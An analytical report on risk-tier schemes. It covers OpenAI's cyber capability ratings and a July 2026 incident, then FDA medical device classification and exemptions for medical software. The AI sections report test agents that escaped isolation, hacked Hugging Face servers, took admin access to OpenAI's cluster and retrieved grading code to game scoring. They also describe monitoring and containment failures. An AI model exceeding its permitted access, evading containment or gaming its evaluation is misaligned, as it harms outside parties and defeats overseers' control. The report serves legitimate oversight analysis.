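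OpenAI gave the formal rating only once it believed its safeguards were good enough for release, so a full halt never took effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days after the rating. In OpenAI's favour, it had tightened security while the evidence was still preliminary, and it delayed parts of Astra's development.

The safeguards had improved. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch forbidden requests that the models don't refuse, and it initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

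### The break-ins of July 2026

The most serious incident of the year began during the kind of test OpenAI uses to assess cyber capabilities. In early July, OpenAI was running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never intended to release. It had removed the safeguards it applies to public products, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another.

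The agents got around both restrictions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol took part. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

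The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents had cheated to get an answer but wrongly believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues likewise concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

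Separately, on 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI says that five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Some of that day's activity came from a second unreleased model, from the same family as Astra but with different later training. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, although a close relative of Astra did misbehave in the same month.

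OpenAI had several chances to act sooner. A team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the security team repaired the affected service, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, 23 days after the alert and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

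Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI for their independent investigation, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the missed warnings in May and June and the events of 19 July, so the account of how OpenAI handled those events comes mainly from the company.

### What the tiers required during testing

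GPT-5.6 Sol had a High cybersecurity rating, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one for the research model. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, and only a few employees used it. The framework could still have covered it if it was a substantial advance on earlier agents, but OpenAI has not publicly said whether it assessed the model on that basis.

A High rating gave only partial protection during a test. It required security controls throughout development, including isolation and monitoring. But it required safeguards against malicious users only for external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model only for large-scale internal use. A test with more than a thousand agents may not have counted as such use, because the framework does not define "large-scale" and testing a model is arguably different from using it. Only the Critical level clearly required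 safeguards against misaligned behaviour throughout development.

This was a serious gap, because a hacking test combines a capable model with reduced safeguards and a reason to attack something. The framework even warned that a highly autonomous model might get past the company's isolation and monitoring systems. OpenAI had tools that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says the current version of these tools would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

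OpenAI has since introduced rules that do cover testing. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. These rules in effect create another tier, with Sol as the cutoff.

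The July events did not change any published rating. On 7 August, OpenAI repeated that Sol was High and attributed Astra's higher rating to separate tests. OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights without announcing a tier for it.

The research model arguably belonged at Critical, which requires a model to be able to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given a broad goal. Its agents discovered unknown flaws, combined them into an attack and broke into what OpenAI itself called "hardened production environments". No one directed the attack, and the agents chose the target themselves.

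However, hundreds of agents worked together for days, used an unusually large amount of computation and found login details that other people had left exposed online. A single agent running the same model might have achieved far less. The attack also did not show that the model could defeat many critical systems, though that is only one of the two ways to reach Critical. The research model looks like a boundary case. OpenAI says it tests models with the best available tools, and teams of cooperating agents are an obvious way to use a model, so it should have explained how it decided which tier this one belonged in.

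### The UK's simulated networks

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, provides the best outside check on the ratings. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over. The institute reported that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

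The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds the number of runs:

| Model | OpenAI's rating | Result on Zero Energy |
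|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 successes in 11 completed runs; an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 successes in 12 runs |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that its fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in twelve attempts could still occur with a lower true success rate, since a model that succeeds 78% of the time would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

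The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The results therefore do not show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a company. It is also unclear how much the setup error helped, so repeating the test without it would be valuable.

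Despite these limits, the institute says the results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. These results mainly concern the part of the definition about carrying out new attacks on well-protected targets, because the models had to find a way through a secured network without human help. The results provide less evidence about whether Astra can find flaws in many real critical systems.

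Tests by the security company Irregular make the jump from Sol to Astra look less abrupt. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra, and neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category. When only a complete takeover of a network counts as success, a moderate improvement in many skills can take a model from failing every attempt to succeeding every time.

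The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered the Zero Energy results reason enough for organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### How quickly a rating can go out of date

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, which gives some support to its High rating, and Astra's success does not make that rating wrong. But any assumption that OpenAI's next model would need similar safeguards quickly became outdated. OpenAI still rated Sol High on 7 August, the same day it announced that Astra might be Critical.

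The AI Security Institute has tried to measure this pace by estimating how long a task, in human working time, models can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Over the seven months between OpenAI's first High and first Critical ratings, task length would grow 1.8-fold at the earlier rate and 2.8-fold at the later one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the institute's projections.

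A company that plans safeguards for its next model using last year's trend may therefore be months late. OpenAI promises in its framework to review its own rules at least once a year, but a yearly review is too slow at this pace. The framework also calls for new tests when a significant change in deployment makes a model's old assessment inapplicable, but OpenAI may not know when customers give a model better tools or let many copies work together.

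### Capable models and badly behaved ones

OpenAI's tiers measure what a model can do, but the July incidents also depended on how the agents behaved. OpenAI later built a test, based on ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests. Astra, which is more capable and has a higher rating, never attempted one.

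This is encouraging, but OpenAI trained Astra to respect security restrictions and designed the test around an incident it had already studied. Astra might behave worse in a situation OpenAI did not anticipate. The result still shows why a capability rating is a poor guide to conduct. Someone choosing between the two models by tier alone would have judged Sol safer to leave in a test environment.

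Sol also misbehaved in a test that the AI Security Institute began on 25 July. Models went beyond the permitted scope in 19 identified events. OpenAI says that two involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. These events give no reason to think that Sol should have had a Critical rating, because a model can ignore a test's limits without exceptional hacking skills.

OpenAI's containment was also weak. Its isolation failed, its reasoning monitors were not running, and staff let the evaluation continue after an alert. Rating the research model Critical beforehand would probably have brought stricter controls, but better isolation or a decision to stop the test in June could have prevented the attack whatever the model's rating. Any error in the ratings concerned the research model's ability. The failures of conduct and containment have other remedies, such as training agents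 to stop when a task is impossible and giving staff clear authority to end a run.

### Legal and political responses

Days later, on 23 July, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which cites the Hugging Face attack and would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems. The requirement would address containment regardless of how a company had rated its model.

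California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's records of the warnings in May and June are likely to matter to that argument. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

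Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission has strong powers over general-purpose models, but The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law has much the same gap as OpenAI's High tier had in July, and closing it would probably require an amendment.

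## Metal hip implants and pelvic mesh: medical devices placed in too low a class

The AI schemes are too new for anyone to have followed a misclassified system from its release to its correction, but the United States has sorted medical devices into risk classes since 1976. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed all-metal artificial hips and vaginal mesh to be sold for years before it required the evidence their risks warranted.

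### Three classes and two main routes to market

Class I is for low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, which need only "general controls", including registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps and adds "special controls", such as performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III is for high-risk devices and normally requires premarket approval, in which the maker must give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. This evidence usually includes clinical data but not always a randomised trial, as the medical professor Rita Redberg points out in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013).

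A new type of device starts in class III automatically, but its maker can avoid premarket approval by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale that does not need approval. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. The FDA decides whether the two devices are equivalent, but the maker picks the predicate and writes the comparison. According to *New Proposed Treatments for Pelvic Organ Prolapse*, about 60% of US devices reach the market through 510(k), 10% through premarket approval and 30% without either.

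Clearance means only that the FDA deems a device no less safe and effective than its predicate, as Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg explain in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). If the predicate was never tested in patients, the new device's safety is also unknown.

Congress also let makers of high-risk class III devices of a type sold before 1976 keep using 510(k) until the FDA issued an order requiring premarket approval for that type. Congress meant this exception to be temporary, and in 1990 it told the FDA to set a schedule for ending it. In December 2012, 19 types of class III device were still reaching patients through 510(k).

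### How small differences add up

Each device in a chain of clearances can closely resemble its predicate while the first and last devices have little in common. Suppose each new device has a failure rate 1.05 times that of its predicate, an increase too small for the clearance tests to detect. After 20 clearances, the failure rate will be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times the original, even if every reviewer follows the rules.

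A device's ancestry can branch because its maker can cite several predicates at once. Ardaugh and colleagues traced one metal hip, DePuy's ASR XL, back through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 hip cups and 15 heads and sleeves. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes the "split predicate" they found. The ASR had three features that each resembled something in an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three.

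The chain of predicates ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Surgeons had long since stopped using them because patients needed repeat operations far more often than with other hips, but the hips still qualified as predicates. Even a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled can serve as a predicate unless the FDA or a court has ordered it off the market. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the law required the agency to accept such predicates.

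### DePuy's ASR hip

In a metal-on-metal hip, both the ball and the cup are metal. Surgeons tried such designs without success in the 1950s and 1960s. Manufacturers returned to them in the 1990s, when they could machine the parts more precisely, hoping the implants would last longer in young, active patients.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced the ASR in 2003. One version was a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thighbone, and the other, the ASR XL, was a total hip replacement. The FDA cleared the ASR XL on 5 August 2005. In its *510(k) Summary* (2005), DePuy claimed equivalence to two other metal hip systems and a set of adapter sleeves because of "similarities in design, material composition, and intended use". DePuy had not run a clinical trial. In its clearance letter, the FDA put the hip in class III and allowed DePuy to sell it under the general controls.

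Ardaugh and colleagues date the clearance to July 2008, but that was a later extension of the range. The FDA had already cleared a version of the cup with three added spikes, described in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR 300 ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*. The July clearance added heads of 57 to 63 mm to a range that had stopped at 55 mm. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that when the agency later reviewed more than 2,000 failed metal hips of various makes, larger heads were among the features associated with heavier wear. The seemingly minor extension therefore took the ASR further in a risky direction.

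The resurfacing version took the other route in the United States and never reached the market. In August 2009 the FDA sent DePuy a "non-approvable" letter for it, which Johnson & Johnson's *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (2012) discusses. *Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request* (Meier, 2012) reported that executives decided to phase out the implant and sell off the stock weeks after the FDA had asked for more safety data. The comparison between the two routes is not entirely fair, because by 2009 the FDA could draw on several years of results from other countries that it had not had in 2005. Still, only the route taken by the resurfacing version required the FDA to look at such results.

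### What the joint registries found

A joint registry records every hip and knee replacement in a country and whether the patient later needs a revision, an operation to repair or replace the implant. Australia's registry was the first to report problems with the ASR. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014), in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*, date the registry's first report of high revision rates to 2007, and Ardaugh and colleagues date its first report on the total hip to September 2008.

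| Registry and version | Revised within | ASR | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, total hip | 5 years | 9.3% | 3.4% for other conventional total hips |
| Australia, resurfacing | 5 years | 10.9% | 4.0% for other resurfacing implants |
| England and Wales, total hip | 5 years | about 13% | less than a quarter of that for all hip replacements |
| England and Wales, resurfacing | 3 years | 7.5% | about 3% under the UK's benchmark |

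The Australian figures come from *Five-year results of the ASR XL Acetabular System and the ASR Hip* (2011), which covered 4,406 total hips and 1,167 resurfacings. The 95% confidence interval for the total hip ran from 7.3% to 11.9%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The English and Welsh rate for the total hip is higher, but the ASR did much worse than the alternatives in both registries.

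Individual surgeons would have found the higher revision rate hard to see. At the Australian rates, a surgeon who implanted 30 ASR total hips would see an average of about three revisions in five years, compared with one for ordinary hips. About 22% of surgeons who implanted 30 ASR hips would see one revision or none. About 8% of those who implanted 30 ordinary hips would see three or more, and might wrongly suspect the implant.

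The registries' findings did not lead to quick action. In 2009 the registry for England and Wales identified the ASR in its annual report as the resurfacing implant with the highest revision rate, but it did not report the implant to the UK regulator until April 2010. That month the regulator issued an alert about all metal-on-metal hips without naming the ASR. Wienroth and colleagues call this a systemic failure and note that almost a quarter of the registry's steering committee came from industry. The British Orthopaedic Association replied that evidence about failures always accumulates slowly.

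DePuy first advised surgeons to change how they positioned the implant. This advice had some basis, since the FDA's review of failed hips linked wear to surgeons and patients as well as to design. But if a hip fails whenever a surgeon positions it slightly wrong, its design is part of the problem. The FDA recorded the cause of the recall as "Device Design", while DePuy has denied in court that the hip was defective.

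DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia at the end of 2009, citing falling demand, and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. *Living with a recalled implant* reports that about 93,000 patients had received one. If surgeons had implanted them at an even rate from July 2003, about 35,000 of those operations would have taken place after 2007, the year of the first Australian report. Sales were surely uneven, so this is only a rough estimate of the delay's effect.

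Joint replacement registries seem to pay for themselves. Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues estimate in *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?* (2025) that Australia's registry cost A$42 million up to June 2022 and produced benefits worth about ten times as much. Only about 5% of the benefit came from recalled implants. Most came from avoided revision operations, an estimate that relies on a model of what would have happened without the registry.

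### The right class with the wrong rules

The metal hips were an unusual false low because the FDA had put them in the correct class long before the ASR existed. In 1982 an advisory panel suggested that performance standards would be enough to control the risks, but the FDA disagreed and placed the hips in class III in 1987. In 2001 a second panel considered moving them down to class II and voted five to two against it, because there was too little long-term follow-up and nobody knew what the fine metal debris would do in the body.

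The FDA agreed with the panel but did not propose an order requiring premarket approval until January 2013, when it also acknowledged that laboratory tests could underestimate wear by a factor of ten. Its proposal cites the Australian registry at length. The FDA issued the final order on 18 February 2016, more than 28 years after the original classification.

Manufacturers had until 18 May 2016 to apply for approval or stop selling their implants. FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems* reports that the agency has approved two resurfacing systems but no metal-on-metal total hip. The two approvals suggest that manufacturers could meet the higher standard. By 2016, however, the order could protect few patients. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 Americans had already received metal-on-metal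 hips, most of them between 2003 and 2010. One type had failed in nearly half of patients within six years.

### Transvaginal mesh

In pelvic organ prolapse, the bladder, womb or bowel drops from its normal position and presses against the vaginal wall. Surgeons can repair the wall with the patient's own tissue, but the prolapse returns in up to 30% of cases. Mesh, a sheet of synthetic netting, was meant to make the repair stronger.

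*Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces this pelvic mesh to ProteGen, a sling whose own predicate was a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* dates ProteGen's clearance to 1997 and reports that its maker withdrew it after complications, including mesh wearing through the vaginal wall in 10% of cases. Meshes whose clearance relied on ProteGen, directly or through other devices, stayed on sale. In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked makers of new mesh for its tensile and bursting strength, but not for evidence of how it stood up to repeated strain, which a pelvic implant undergoes every day.

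The FDA cleared the first mesh designed specifically for prolapse in 2001, as a class II device. *The Role of Vaginal Mesh Procedures in Pelvic Organ Prolapse Surgery* estimates that companies later developed about 100 synthetic mesh devices. In October 2008 the FDA warned doctors and patients about complications, after more than 1,000 reports of serious harm from mesh used for prolapse and incontinence. It issued a second warning in 2011.

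These reports show that harm occurred but not how often. Doctors and manufacturers report only some complications, and the number of reports rises with the number of operations. The FDA had no registry to compare mesh with surgery without mesh, so it had a weaker basis for action than the Australians had with the ASR hip implant.

In April 2014 the FDA proposed moving transvaginal prolapse mesh to class III and requiring premarket approval. It finalised both changes in 2016. Sales continued, because the law gives makers of a newly classified device 30 months to apply for approval. Makers of the metal hips had been given only 90 days because their 30-month period had run out decades earlier.

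On 16 April 2019 the FDA ordered the last two manufacturers, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling the mesh because they had not given reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh*). The FDA had wanted evidence that mesh worked better than surgery without it (American Hospital Association, 2019). Reclassification had introduced this comparison; under 510(k), manufacturers needed to show only that a new mesh matched an older one.

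The order applied to one use of mesh, not to the material itself. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG, 2025) points out that the order did not cover mesh slings for stress incontinence or mesh placed through the abdomen.

### How long the corrections took

| | ASR total hip | Time since clearance | Prolapse mesh | Time since clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First US clearance | August 2005 | | 2001 | |
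| First public warning from a registry | September 2008 | 3 years | None | |
| First warning from a regulator | April 2010 (UK) | 4 years 8 months | October 2008 | about 7 years |
| End of sales | August 2010 | 5 years | April 2019 | about 18 years |
| Class III rules in force on paper | February 2016 | 10 years 6 months | 2016 | about 15 years |

The events in the last two rows happened in a different order for the two devices. DePuy took its hip off the market more than five years before the FDA changed the rules, so the re-tiering mainly stopped other companies from selling similar hips. Mesh was re-tiered first, and the sales ban depended on that change. For both devices, the FDA took longer to change the rules after a regulator's first warning than the regulator had taken to issue it. For the hip, the warning took less than five years and the rule change almost six more. For mesh, the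 warning took about seven years and the rule change more than seven more.

### Patients who already had the implants

A recall stops further sales, but devices already implanted remain in patients. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) includes instructions for surgeons to inform ASR patients and check them at least once a year for five years. For patients with symptoms or a steeply angled cup, surgeons were to consider scans and blood tests for cobalt and chromium. If a result was above 7 parts per billion, they were to repeat the test three months later. If a scan showed damaged tissue, they were to consider another operation.

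Later studies weakened the case for that cutoff. In May 2011, the FDA had ordered all five US manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hips to study their patients. Interim results showed that some people with blood metal levels above 7 parts per billion had no symptoms, while some with lower levels had complications. Blood metal was therefore another imperfect proxy, used to decide which patients needed help.

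Following up patients with a recalled implant takes a lot of work. One hospital had put ASR implants into 887 patients. *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* describes how it screened those with the total hip. Each patient filled in a questionnaire and had a physical examination, blood tests, X-rays and a further scan. When someone asked the FDA to create a trust fund to pay for failed metal hips, the agency replied that this was outside the scope of its order.

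Many patients went to court instead. In 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about 8,000 US claimants a settlement estimated at $2.47 billion, or roughly $300,000 each. In 2016 an Australian court approved another settlement, for A$250 million.

The lighter review may have helped these patients to sue. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that federal law did not block design-defect claims over a device cleared through 510(k), because the review had imposed no specific requirements on the design. In 2008 the Court ruled that federal law did block claims over a device with premarket approval. The stricter process therefore gives companies some protection from lawsuits that 510(k) clearance does not. This is a reason to want the higher tier, but evidently not a strong enough one to make companies seek it.

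The FDA told women who had received prolapse mesh to continue their routine check-ups and report any symptoms to their doctor. It did not recommend removing mesh that was causing no problems.

### What recalls reveal about the two routes

Two bad cases do not show that a route usually fails. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011), by Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, is the best-known attempt to study the question systematically. It traced how devices had reached the market in the 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening or likely to cause serious harm. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*, 71% had come through 510(k) and 19% through premarket approval.

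It is tempting to conclude that 510(k) devices are nearly four times as dangerous. But far more devices come through 510(k), so it would account for most recalls even if the two routes were equally good. Using the rough shares given earlier:

| Route | Serious recalls, 2005–2009 | Share of recalls | Approximate share of devices | Recalls per 1% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 80 | 71% | 60% | 1.3 |
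| Premarket approval | 21 | 19% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Exempt from both | 8 | 7% | 30% | 0.3 |

On this measure, devices with premarket approval were recalled about 1.6 times as often as those cleared through 510(k). The ratio depends heavily on the denominator. According to the National Center for Health Research's *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, only 1% of new device reviews used premarket approval. If the rest had all gone through 510(k), the ratio would be about 26.

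Neither figure means that premarket approval makes devices worse. It covers pacemakers and heart valves, which can kill when they fail, so a fault that would be a nuisance in a simpler device leads to a serious recall. To find the effect of the review itself, researchers would have to compare similar devices that went through different routes.

A device in the right class can still be recalled, for example because a factory contaminated a batch, so a review route's recall rate differs from the share of its devices that were placed in too low a class. Zuckerman and colleagues came closer to counting classification errors when they judged that 12% of the recalled 510(k) devices, or about ten, should have had the stricter review because their uses were risky or life-sustaining. The count is a minimum because it leaves out misclassified devices that were never recalled.

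The study's list of the highest-risk recalls would have left out some of the worst failures. The FDA grades recalls by urgency, with class I the most serious, and it put the recall of DePuy's ASR hip in class II. The study would therefore have missed the hip even if DePuy had recalled it a year earlier.

A 2025 literature survey, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, reports that 4.3% of 510(k) devices had a predicate that was under recall at the time. Devices whose predicates had a past or ongoing recall were more likely to be recalled themselves. This may be because faults pass from predicates to later devices, or because some kinds of device, such as complicated pumps, are recalled often regardless of their predicates. The survey also cites a random sample of 1,000 cleared devices, of which only 17.5% had any published research,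 so outsiders have little to check for most of them.

### The case for keeping 510(k)

The FDA replied to Zuckerman and colleagues that 80 serious recalls was a small number and, relative to the number of clearances, it was. Maisel's *510(k) Premarket Notification Analysis of FDA Recall Data* reports 48,402 clearances between 1996 and 2009, an average of about 17,000 every five years. Eighty recalls is less than one for every 200 clearances, although some of the recalled devices were older and a single recall can cover several clearances.

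Most new devices are small changes to old ones. If every change needed a trial, manufacturers would delay improvements, including ones that make devices safer. Premarket approval also costs more and takes longer, which favours large companies and the designs they already sell.

Trials would not have exposed the problem with the hips quickly either. To distinguish a 9.3% revision rate from a 3.4% one with 80% power, researchers would need about 265 patients in each group and five years of follow-up. A trial that began when the FDA cleared the ASR in 2005 would have finished in about 2010, the year of the recall. Ardaugh and colleagues think a trial could have revealed the problem sooner, because the gap was visible in the Australian registry after nine months, but the registry included thousands of patients.

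The strongest reason for a trial is that it limits how many people face an unknown risk. With a trial, about 265 patients would have received the ASR while doctors waited for the results, instead of tens of thousands. This argument applies much more to permanent implants than to devices a patient can stop using. A sensible reform would keep 510(k) for most class II devices but bar predicates that failed in patients, even if no regulator had ordered them off the market.

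The Institute of Medicine recommended replacing 510(k) altogether in 2011, according to a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, but Congress kept the process.

### Moving a device up or down a class

The FDA can move a type of device to another class under section 513(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Until 2012 it had to write a full regulation each time. Congress then allowed it to use an administrative order, which is meant to be quicker, though the FDA still has to publish a proposal, hear from an expert panel and consider comments. The mesh reclassification took about two years from proposal to final order, much less time than the FDA took to make the proposal.

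Section 513(e) also lets the FDA move a device from class III down to class II if experience shows that special controls are enough to manage its risks. Later versions then need only 510(k) clearance. This corrects classifications that were too high and frees reviewers for more dangerous devices. These decisions depend heavily on the evidence, as the 2001 panel on metal hips shows. Two more votes for class II would have produced a majority for abandoning premarket approval just before surgeons began implanting the hips in large numbers.

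The FDA continues to place implants in class II. In June 2026 it published an order placing a partial shoulder replacement with a ceramic head and metal stem in that class, and said that this would improve access to innovative devices "in part by reducing regulatory burdens" (FDA). The order appears to classify a new type of device for the first time rather than reclassify an existing one under section 513(e), and it formalised a decision in effect since December 2022. Special controls may well be adequate for this shoulder. But other companies can now cite it as a predicate, so if the FDA has underestimated its risks, the same mistake could carry over to every device that relies on it.

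## Medical software at the edge of device regulation

Even a toothbrush, a class I device, has to meet the FDA's general controls. US law does not count some software as a medical device, including some that helps doctors choose treatments. Its makers do not have to register it with the FDA, show that it works or report injuries. Wrongly treating software as a non-device therefore removes more protection than putting it in too low a class.

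Congress set the boundary of device regulation for medical software in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption for some software that advises health professionals. Another exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The maker decides whether its product qualifies. Unlike a provider that exempts itself from the AI Act's high-risk tier, the maker does not have to register the product.

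### Software that advises doctors

Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four of the law's conditions. The examples below come from Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the guidance, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing by FDA officials.

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses one glucose result from a laboratory | Uses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
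| It works with medical information | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses genetic data with no established relevance to the recommendation |
| It supports a health professional's decision | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| The professional can review the basis for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software | Suggests care for chronic back pain | Suggests care for back pain after an accident, when treatment may be urgent |

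None of the conditions depends on how accurate the software is. They are proxies, and the fourth is based on the assumption that a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The FDA recognises that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when they are in a hurry, which is why urgent uses fail this condition. But software that gives bad advice could still be exempt if it gives clear reasons and the doctor has plenty of time to read them.

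The FDA's 2022 guidance read the conditions strictly. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the guidance treated software as a device if it gave the user one specific answer instead of a list of options. MedTech Dive reports that this included software that gives a risk score for a condition. The FDA also dropped an earlier proposal to regulate low-risk software more leniently, which Arnold & Porter (2022) thought might reflect concern about tools built into hospital records. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the FDA had added conditions not in the law (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

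In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. This covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA also clarified that routine vital signs taken at separate appointments generally do not amount to a "pattern".

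The new policy moves many products to a lower tier, but they are still legally devices, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again without asking Congress. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, a question on which doctors often disagree.

Time pressure also creates boundary cases. The FDA regards software as a device if it predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, because the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction. But its officials added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could leave the doctor enough time to do so.

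### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The wellness exemption led to a public dispute in 2025. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, had introduced Blood Pressure Insights without FDA clearance. The feature gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. FDA's *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), a warning letter dated 14 July, called the feature an unauthorised medical device.

WHOOP argued that it did not intend its blood pressure feature to diagnose or treat any disease and that the law exempts wellness software. Its marketing linked blood pressure to sleep and performance.

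The FDA replied that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the label says. It had already cleared blood pressure monitors whose labels did not mention either condition. It also pointed to WHOOP's colour-coded gauge and its use of the phrase "medical-grade". WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's view, partly because some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

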